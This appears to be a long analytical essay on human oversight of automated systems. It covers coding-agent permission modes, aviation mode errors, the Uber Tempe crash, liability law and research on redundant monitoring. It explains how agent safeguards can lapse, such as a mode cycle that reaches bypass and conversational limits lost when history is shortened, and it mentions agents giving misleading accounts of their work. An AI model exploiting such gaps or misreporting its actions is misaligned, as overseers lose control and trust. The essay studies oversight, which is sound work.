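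The keyboard shortcut for changing modes is closer to the classic mode error. Pressing Shift+Tab moves the session to the next mode in a cycle. From Manual, three presses normally lead to auto mode. If the user started the session with bypass available, three presses lead to bypass mode and a fourth leads to auto. In that session, a user who presses three times out of habit and doesn't look at the status bar would turn off nearly all the checks while trying to turn on automatic ones.

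Shift+Tab also does two different things in plan mode, where the agent is supposed to propose changes before making any. Normally, it leaves plan mode. When the agent has presented a plan and is waiting for an answer, Shift+Tab approves the plan, and the agent starts editing.

"Plan mode" doesn't always mean the same thing. It normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. In a terminal session with bypass available, the agent still has instructions not to edit, but nothing stops it if it tries.

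Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". In auto mode, the classifier will then block the agent from uploading code to a shared repository. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check. Long sessions eventually have to shorten their history, and if that removes the message, the limit can disappear too. A user who doesn't know this will expect the limit to last until they lift it. Anthropic recommends writing a rule instead when someone needs a hard guarantee.

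### What drivers think their cars are doing

Drivers deal with fewer modes than pilots or programmers, but they get much less training. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers on five driver assistance systems that all required constant supervision. Of the people asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For each of the other systems, the figure was a third or less.

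Because the survey gave people the systems' names but not their makers, the results suggest that the word "Autopilot" itself is misleading. Some people presumably knew Autopilot was Tesla's, though, and may have answered based on the company's reputation.

Owning such a car doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a second survey, which the institute published in 2022, 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, as did 42% of regular Autopilot users and 12% of regular users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

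Drivers can be comfortable doing something without believing it is safe, and Super Cruise does let them take their hands off the wheel on some roads. But all three systems leave the driver responsible for watching the road. The surveys are several years old and the systems have changed since, but the gap in understanding that Kim and colleagues found in 2026 suggests that the confusion persists.

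Drivers like these can know which mode they are in and still be wrong about what they have to do in it. An "Autopilot on" display wouldn't correct the mistake.

### Remedies and their evidence

Sarter and Woods proposed several remedies in 1993 but admitted that researchers had barely begun to study what worked. A later review, Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, describes countermeasures developed since then. Like the early studies, it lists poor feedback and inadequate understanding of the automation among the main causes of mode errors.

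**Fewer modes and simpler transitions** have the strongest rationale, because nobody has to know about a transition that the designer has removed. After Flight 214, the NTSB called for a less complex design as well as better training. Anthropic could similarly keep broad allow rules inactive in Manual mode until the user restores them, but users would then see more prompts and have more approval fatigue. Sarter and Woods also point out that manufacturers add modes because different customers want different things, so there will always be pressure to add more.

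Another option is to require someone to acknowledge a transition. Airlines do this with callouts, in which one pilot announces a mode change so that the other pilot can check it. In *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to reinforce callouts in its training. But the procedure existed before the accident, and the pilot skipped it when he was busy, which is when a mode error is most likely.

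Software can require acknowledgement by refusing to continue without it. Sarter and Woods discuss a strict version in which every person and machine on the team must agree to each input, and object that this defeats the purpose of dividing the work. Required acknowledgement would also add to approval fatigue, so it seems best to reserve it for the few transitions that give the person a new duty or leave a duty unassigned. The engineer could handle one question when she switches to Manual, such as whether to restore the rule that lets Python run unchecked.

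**A display that names the person's current duty** would help users who know the mode but misunderstand it. The Asiana display showed the autothrottle's mode, "HOLD", when it could have shown the pilots' duty, "You control speed". For the engineer, "manual mode on" could become "you review commands, except Python". No trial has shown that wording like this prevents errors with coding agents, and the Asiana crew might have missed it anyway, since all three overlooked the ten-second announcement. Sarter and Woods suggest using sound or touch to signal a change, because pilots are often looking elsewhere.

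People can know that they are supervising an AI agent and still do it badly. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, asked people to supervise an agent as it used websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. The supervisors could watch every step and override the agent at any time, so there was little doubt about their role. Their oversight helped the agent avoid more of the manipulative designs, but it also narrowed their attention and increased their mental workload.

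An alarm about the consequence doesn't require anyone to understand the mode. The 777 had a low-speed warning, but Boeing had designed it for cruising at altitude, and it came too late to help near the ground. The NTSB called for a warning that accounts for the aircraft's height and how long its engines take to respond. For the engineer, an equivalent alarm would go off when customers' logins start to fail. It could have alerted her before her colleague did, whichever mode she thought the agent was in.

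## Who answers for the failure when one person holds every role

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel but looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez and declined to charge Uber.

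The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account. Uber called Vasquez a "vehicle operator", but the software did the driving. Her job was to monitor it, take over when necessary and record test events.

### From two people to one

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, two people rode in each test car. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* calls their positions pilot and co-pilot. The pilot watched the car's driving and took over when necessary. The co-pilot looked out for abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped navigate and talked to the base. The co-pilot also used a laptop to note events that the engineers might want to study, a task Uber called tagging.

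Uber phased out the co-pilots in September and October 2017, and Vasquez began working alone on 25 October. The company told the NTSB it made the change because a tablet it had installed made tagging simple enough for the person in the driver's seat, and because using one person per car let it run more cars.

The tablet replaced the laptop, but it couldn't announce road signs or detect that the driver had stopped watching. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining person more to do, because she had to look away from the road to tag an event. It also removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her duties. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, thought Uber had dropped the second person partly because the tests were going so well. In a separate statement, he accused the company, as well as the driver, of automation complacency.

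Uber could still have checked on its drivers, because each car had a camera facing inward. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. In effect, nobody was doing the job of monitoring the drivers, although the cameras and the phone rule could give the impression that somebody was.

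### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Is travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert | Is looking down |
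| About 1 | Is still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control when she steers | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, because it trained its drivers to watch for them.

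The company had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the driver could take over. If braking within the software's limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though braking harder would have made the impact less severe. The driver was therefore responsible for the most urgent emergencies, but the car gave no alert until the delay was over.

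A rough calculation shows how badly this suited a human. A car travelling at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph, and its recorded speeds put it about 73 feet from the point of impact. The police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 *g*, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. At the software's limit of 0.71 *g* it needed about 88 feet. Full braking at that instant would therefore have stopped the car just in time or, allowing for the moment that brakes take to build up force, made it hit her slowly. No driver could have managed this, since drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average just to respond.

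Volvo, which built the car, had fitted automatic emergency braking that might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an obvious interest in the result. But in an independent test with a dummy, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed down significantly.

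Nineteen minutes before the crash, the software alerted Vasquez that it was switching itself off. She took control three seconds later, tagged the event, and soon turned the software back on. This was only one takeover, and it may have been an easy one, but it suggests that she could do the fallback's job when alerted.

In the final seconds, nothing alerted her until it was too late. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been useless if she had again taken three seconds to respond. The design relied on her noticing the hazard herself, and she was not watching for one. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. On the same stretch of road on her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break and nothing had happened. She had completed the route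 73 times with the software driving.

### Probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of Vasquez, who was distracted by her phone throughout the trip, to monitor the road and the automated system. The contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

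The case against Vasquez is strong. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked her view. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided her or at least hit her at a lower speed.

But other changes would probably have saved Herzberg too. Volvo's braking system could have done so, and in Uber's simulation, the software the company was using six months after the crash recognised her as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If several changes would each have prevented the death, physical causation alone can't explain why one failure is ranked as the probable cause and the others only as contributing factors. The ranking also seems to depend on whose job it was to prevent the crash, and Uber had given that job to Vasquez.

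The NTSB says its investigations do not assign fault or blame, and US law prevents people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence. Readers can still easily take its wording as a judgment about who was at fault.

The report also describes her behaviour in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It calls the 26.5-second look "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction", but calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If such distraction is typical, Uber should have expected it from anyone in that seat. But streaming a television show goes well beyond checking a reliable machine less often, and the people in Parasuraman's experiment missed failures while doing other work the researchers had given them.

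Tagging doesn't explain the distraction either, because Vasquez hadn't touched the tablet for 19 minutes. Merging the roles probably mattered more because it left her alone than because it added tagging to her job. It is hard to imagine her streaming a show for 39 minutes on public roads with a colleague in the next seat whose job was to watch for anything unusual.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision about charges to neighbouring Yavapai County, according to a letter from the Yavapai County Attorney (Polk, 2019). Her office found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she gave no further explanation. By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

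Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports.

LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor told the hearing Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. It also reports the defence's reply that a crash was bound to happen once Uber put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor was wrong that this was her only job, since Uber also instructed her to tag events and take over in emergencies, but watching the road was the duty that mattered that night.

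Her lawyers also said that she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone, which was on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, work distracted her, and the conflict between her duties was much more direct than the NTSB believed. The streaming records show that the show was playing throughout the trip, but not where she was looking. However, she had earlier told investigators that the work phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been using the tablet, and the tablet's data contradicts the second claim. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested either account.

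### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who work with complex automation can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it. A person in this position is a **moral crumple zone**, who protects the technology's reputation and often the people who designed and managed it.

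Elish's paper opens with the Tempe crash but predates the NTSB's final report and the charges against Vasquez. It is about how the public perceives blame rather than legal liability, though Elish suspects that these perceptions influence courts and official inquiries. In the days after the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that she couldn't rule out charges against the driver.

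One of the paper's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident much worse by shutting off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, because they thought there was too much water in the system. No instrument showed them the level directly, and the tank they used to infer it stayed full. Managers had also put off dealing with a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks, but newspapers still blamed human error.

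Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press reported a computer mistake. Elish points out that these accidents became public slowly, after investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault, and that the technicians had almost no way to know the machine was malfunctioning. An operator is more likely to become a moral crumple zone after a sudden, widely reported accident that happened while they were at the controls.

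Vasquez fits the idea less well than the Three Mile Island operators. They were trying to do their jobs with misleading information, whereas she had a clear view, working brakes and enough time, and chose to look at something else. She deserved some of the blame she received.

The NTSB did little to protect the technology, either. More than half of its 19 findings concern Uber's design or management, and all six of its recommendations went to organisations. The criminal case is closer to Elish's description, because it ended with one conviction and no charge against the company. But without Polk's reasons, it is impossible to tell whether the evidence against Uber was weak or the law made it too hard to prosecute a company for this kind of failure.

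Much of the disagreement about who was responsible comes from looking at different periods. Vasquez had more control than anyone else in the last six seconds before the crash, but Uber had almost all of it in the preceding months, when it decided how many people sat in the car, whether Volvo's automatic emergency braking stayed on and whether anyone looked at the recordings. An inquiry that concentrates on the last few seconds will nearly always hold the operator responsible.

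### Roles that the law creates

Seventeen days before the crash, Arizona's governor issued an order on automated vehicles. According to the NTSB, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to declare that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop, if the system failed. Uber did not have to declare this because Vasquez was in the car. The order therefore treated a human's presence as a substitute for evidence about the machine. A declaration wouldn't have saved Herzberg, however, since the state had no way of checking it and the software did not detect that it was failing.

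The EU, the UK and Germany have defined the human role in more detail:

| Law | Role | What the role involves | What it excuses the holder from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Person assigned to human oversight | Understanding and monitoring the system, and overriding or stopping it when necessary | Nothing in particular |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | User-in-charge | Staying fit to drive and taking over when the car demands it | Watching the road, and criminal liability for how the car drives itself |
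| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Licensed no-user-in-charge operator, usually a company | Detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody on board is in charge | Answering for how the car drives, which falls to the company that obtained its authorisation |
| German Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021 | Technical supervisor | Approving manoeuvres the car proposes, switching it off if necessary, and contacting passengers after it stops | Driving, and watching the car continuously |

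The EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed this to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

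The Act puts these duties on organisations, so an overseer who misses an error does not personally break Article 14. But the Act doesn't protect the overseer from being blamed under other laws or by an employer. It also generally doesn't stop a deployer from giving the overseer a conflicting job. The main exception is remote identification of people, for example from camera footage, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Moving a company's database is unlikely to count as a high-risk use, so the engineer with the coding agent would probably have no role under the Act.

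UK law is much clearer. A car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. Vasquez was supposed to be monitoring the car for that purpose, so she would have remained the driver, with a driver's full liability.

A user-in-charge, by contrast, may stop watching. The car must give this person enough time to take over and cope safely if they don't respond. The immunity ends when that time runs out, even if the person has not taken over. The company that obtained the car's authorisation answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The government has been aiming to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

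The strength of this approach is that a company can't sell a car as self-driving and then blame the person inside for failing to supervise it. But it does little for people who still have to supervise, which vigilance research suggests is the job people do worst. They get no immunity, no matter how reliable the car usually is or how long they have been watching it.

Germany's technical supervisor usually oversees a self-driving car remotely. The car must detect when it reaches its limits and put itself into a minimal risk condition. If it can't continue under its normal rules, it may propose a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The car's keeper, usually the company running the service, must make sure someone fills the role, and its insurance must also cover that person.

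The user-in-charge and the technical supervisor are both fallbacks who don't have to monitor the car, so both depend on it to alert them when they are needed. Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, but those changes never triggered an alert. A law can excuse people from watching only if someone has established that the car will alert them when it should.

### Requiring a human without saying what for

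Legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that laws often require a human without saying what the human should accomplish. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, keeping a system running in an emergency, slowing decisions down, justifying decisions, respecting the dignity of the people affected, and being someone to hold accountable.

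These purposes can require different people and conditions. Someone meant to slow a decision down needs permission to cause delays, while someone who takes over in an emergency has to be fast. The three scholars also criticise the assumption that adding a human to a machine combines the strengths of both, since it can just as easily combine their weaknesses. They recommend that lawmakers state the human's purpose and regulate the person and the machine as one system.

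Arizona's earlier rules, from 2015, illustrate the problem because they required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. Stating a person's purpose is not enough, however. Uber told Vasquez in some detail what she was there to do and trained her for three weeks, but it had given her a task that people do badly and left her to do it alone.

Accountability is central to Ben Green's objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He thinks such policies are worse than useless because they legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have to reject by saying that an employee will catch its mistakes, and then blame the employee for any that get through.

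Green would require the agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the tool suits the task and that people can oversee it as planned. The public would have a chance to review the evidence. The NTSB recommended something similar for Arizona after the crash. Before the state allowed any testing, companies would have to explain how they would deal with inattentive drivers, and a group of experts would assess the plan.

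This seems right for a test car on a public road. It would be harder to justify for every use of AI, because some tools make fewer mistakes than the people they replace, even if nobody can oversee them well. Green's conclusion about human ability may also be too general. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that the evidence is mixed but cite studies in which people caught automated systems' errors. They think it would be a mistake to dismiss human oversight before working out what it needs to succeed.

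### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does, or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
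- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do what the role requires.

The first three together make a person morally responsible, so their summary of effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the system and the risk.

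Vasquez had causal power until the last second or so. She also had access to what she needed to know, because she could have seen Herzberg by looking up. Whether she had self-control is harder to judge. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of automated vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person can't help letting their mind wander, and say that such oversight would be ineffective. If Vasquez was in that position, by their definition she was not fully responsible for what she missed.

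Reaching for a phone is more of a choice than daydreaming, so the safety driver probably had enough self-control to be responsible but didn't intend to watch. Uber did not have effective oversight whether she was on her phone or daydreaming. The account also allows several people to be responsible for the same risk, so her responsibility doesn't reduce the company's.

The conditions also show gaps in Article 14. It provides causal power by requiring that people can override and stop the system, and epistemic access by requiring that they can understand it. For self-control, it requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. This is a weak safeguard because a tired person can know about automation bias and still miss an error. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the text, as Sterz and colleagues note, because the law regulates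 people's actions and rarely their motives.

Their framework partly answers Green, since it gives an agency something specific to prove before relying on an overseer. It doesn't specify how much proof is enough, and the researchers admit that words such as "sufficient" leave this open. The framework answers Crootof, Kaminski and Price only for oversight meant to reduce risk. A company could employ someone just to have a person to hold accountable. That person might serve this purpose without meeting any of the four conditions, so a company could create a moral crumple zone deliberately.

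Sterz and colleagues warn that role conflicts can undermine an overseer's intentions. They describe a manager who must choose the strongest candidates for a job while checking that the AI system ranking them is fair. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the ranking unchanged.

The engineer's roles conflicted in a similar way. When her company asks who was responsible for the deleted table, the log will show that she approved the command. Her approval proves that she had causal power, because she could have refused, but not that she had the epistemic access or self-control that responsibility also requires.

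## Dividing the roles between people

The engineer's approval was the only human check on the command that deleted the table. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals try not to depend on one person in this way by having someone other than the operator watch, advise or take over. They also have rules for passing a role from one person to the next.

### Two pilots with different jobs

On an airliner, the **pilot flying** controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The **pilot monitoring** watches that path, the instruments and the automation, and usually also handles the radio and reads the checklists. The captain and first officer often swap these roles from flight to flight, but the captain stays in command in either role. Airlines used to call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying", which didn't describe the job.

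Airline procedures require the monitoring pilot to make particular callouts, for example when the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, or when its speed or rate of descent leaves the permitted range during an approach. The pilot flying has to respond. If they don't, the monitoring pilot knows that something may be wrong with the other pilot as well as with the aircraft.

To pass control, one pilot says "you have control", and the other takes the controls and answers "I have control". The first pilot keeps flying until the answer comes, and in many versions then confirms it. The exchange takes a few seconds and prevents a role from being left unfilled, as happens when two engineers each assume the other has read the agent's code.

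These practices don't always work. On Asiana Flight 214, the monitoring pilot also missed the autothrottle's change of mode. A spoken exchange settles only who is flying, not who should decide to abandon a landing.

### An adviser who doesn't touch the controls

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required nuclear plants to have a **shift technical advisor** on duty. The advisor had engineering training and, in an emergency, would assess the state of the plant and advise the shift supervisor without operating anything.

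During the accident, the pressure in the reactor system fell while the tank that misled the operators stayed full, which together pointed to a leak. Someone busy with pumps and alarms has little time to check whether the current theory fits all the readings, so the advisor's job was to do that.

In 1985 the commission let plants have a senior operator with the right engineering background also do the job. One argument for this is that an adviser who never runs the plant may know it less well and have trouble getting the crew to listen. But someone doing both jobs may be busy operating when the crew most needs a second opinion. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show which arrangement is safer.

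### Handing over a patient

Dividing roles creates handovers, and people lose information in them. Hospitals have tested a remedy called I-PASS, a fixed order for what one doctor tells the next at a change of shift: how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of things to do, what might go wrong and what to do about it, and a synthesis, in which the receiving doctor repeats the main points. As with "I have control", the handover isn't complete until the receiver has answered.

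In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) measured errors before and after nine hospitals introduced a patient handover programme, which included training for junior doctors and observation by senior ones. The hospitals ran paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada and had 10,740 admissions in total, according to MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors*. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. According to Medical Xpress (2014), injuries due to errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions, and handovers took no longer than before.

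The Hospitalist (2015) cautions that a before-and-after comparison can't establish what caused the drop in errors. Something else at the hospitals may have improved in the same period, though it would have to explain a drop of almost a quarter. The checklist also came with so much training and observation that its own effect is hard to isolate.

A later study, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), examined 705 written handovers and found a smaller benefit. Eight of the nine elements it looked for had improved 18 months later, but there was no significant change in hospital readmissions. Better handovers may prevent errors that are too small or too rare to show up in readmissions.

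### What two monitors should catch

Suppose two people each catch 60% of an agent's errors, independently of each other. Both miss a given error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%.

Usually their misses are related. If each person misses a share *m* of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if unrelated, 1 if they always miss the same ones), together they catch

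1 − m² − ρm(1 − m)

With *m* at 0.4, this comes to 0.84 − 0.24ρ:

| Correlation between misses | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 60% |

The two people's misses can be correlated even if they never talk to each other. Suppose each person catches 90% of the easy half of the errors and 30% of the hard half. Each still catches 60% overall. Together they catch 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones, or 75% of the total, because the second person mostly finds errors the first has already found.

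Two monitors also raise more false alarms if either can stop the agent. In the earlier signal detection example, the engineer who caught 60% of harmful commands stopped 1.3% of harmless ones. Two independent monitors like her would stop about 2.6% of harmless commands. If she had worked alone but objected more readily, until she also stopped 2.6%, she would have caught about 70% of the harmful ones. So about 10 of the 24 percentage points that a second monitor adds at best could be gained without a second monitor.

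### Crews that did no better than individuals

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether crews catch more of an automated system's mistakes than people working alone, and found no difference. According to Skitka's NASA report on the experiment, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, 48 students flew a simplified flight simulation alone and 96 flew it in crews of two. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students could have caught all of these errors by checking gauges and a map that they knew to be accurate.

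On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If one person alone misses 1.85 of six events, two people working independently should both miss only about 0.6. The crews missed far more than that.

However, the co-pilots in this experiment also had to do 75 multiplication problems, to imitate a real co-pilot's other work, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The co-pilot was therefore a part-time monitor, much like the engineer, and the experiment provides little evidence about a colleague who has nothing else to do.

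Skitka also found that telling people they must verify the aid's messages made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message. Explaining the two kinds of mistake that people make with automation reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from the aid, from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't report.

One explanation for the crews' poor results is **social loafing**, which means putting less effort into a task when others share it. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) measured this directly in people who cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who expected to be judged only as a team checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

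Reduced effort may not fully explain why pairs showed no detectable advantage over one person. Suppose someone working alone catches 60% of failures, and each member of a pair catches a quarter fewer, or 45%. If they miss failures independently, the pair still catches about 70%. A reduction of a quarter each cancels the benefit of a second person only if someone working alone catches more than about 89%. Below that level, either the partners also tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect their advantage.

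In another group, people working in pairs expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

### Looking without seeing

People can also loaf when their partner is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot was right for the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five defects. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

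The two groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of each board. They also reported working about equally hard. The researchers suspect that people who trusted the robot searched as much but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a company can't use the time a file was open to tell whether the reviewer was paying attention.

With only 42 students and five defects that the robot missed, the size of the difference is uncertain. The result also isn't a reason to remove the first check. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a student who kept those marks and found 3.3 more would end up with about 94, compared with about 77 (roughly 80%) for students working alone. The second check was worse than it could have been, but the combination was still much better than a person alone because the robot was nearly always right.

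Hiding the first person's findings from the second might help. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people look for rare targets in images, as in breast screening. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, while pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 70.9%. People in the pairs worked at least as hard as those working alone, and the pairs' result was close to what would be expected from each partner's own results if the two missed targets independently. The pairs also used about twice as much time and raised nearly twice as many false alarms, 3.0 per session instead of 1.6.

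Second inspectors who could see the marks of a very reliable first inspector spent less time searching each image. They raised fewer false alarms than the first inspectors, and there was no clear difference in how many targets the two groups found. Cymek also describes an earlier experiment in which inspectors had other tasks, and those who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less and caught fewer faults. Hiding the first verdict therefore seems most worthwhile when the second person is busy, as people in offices nearly always are.

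### When a second person is worth having

The experiments with poor results mostly gave two people the same display and the same job, and judged them together. A second person adds more when they have different information from the first. Two engineers who read the same one-line prompt will both fail to see what the script does, however careful they are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did, so two engineers who read the agent's own summary may also share a mistake. A reviewer who looks at the database itself is much less likely to miss the same things.

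Giving the second person a **different task** helps for a similar reason. The monitoring pilot has a list of things to check and call out, and the shift technical advisor had a question to answer about the whole plant. A reviewer who is only told "Please have a look as well" has no such list or question, and can easily assume that the first person has covered everything.

The evidence for **personal accountability** is encouraging but less consistent. Individual feedback worked in Cymek's 2018 experiment. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make airline pilots feel accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. Telling people they are responsible is probably less effective than telling them that somebody will check what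 they personally missed.

That requires knowing what they missed. Researchers can count the misses in an experiment because they planted the failures. The engineer's company doesn't know how many harmful commands its reviewers let through last month, so any feedback would have to come from incidents or deliberately planted errors.

### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed merging the cockpit roles again for part of each long flight. One pilot would fly alone at cruising altitude for up to two and a half hours while the other slept. The sleeping pilot would be only a fallback, and the pilot flying would do everything else. Airlines could then use fewer pilots on these flights.

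The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether having one pilot on duty would be as safe as having two. As part of this research, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. A researcher took the captain to a briefing room or coffee bar, leaving the other pilot to deal with a sick passenger on one flight and a double hydraulic failure on another.

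One pilot decided to divert to an airport that was closed, and discovered the mistake himself when he had to explain his decision to the returning captain. Another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after a hydraulic failure and noticed only because this set off a second warning. During the hydraulic failure, three of the nine pilots rated their mental workload at 8 or more out of 10.

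The fallback had trouble staying in role. People who have just woken up think poorly for a while, so the procedure barred the returning captain from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes. Most captains broke this rule, in five crews on the first flight and six on the second, often by starting to work out the landing distance. This did no harm because they hadn't really been asleep. But Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, warn that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes and that people are bad at judging their own. A captain who has really just woken up may be just as impatient and much less fit to help.

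Several first officers also said they would hesitate to wake a captain for what might turn out to be nothing. The engineer may be just as reluctant to interrupt a senior colleague over a command that is probably harmless. The pilots wanted clear criteria for when to call, so they wouldn't have to weigh the embarrassment against the risk.

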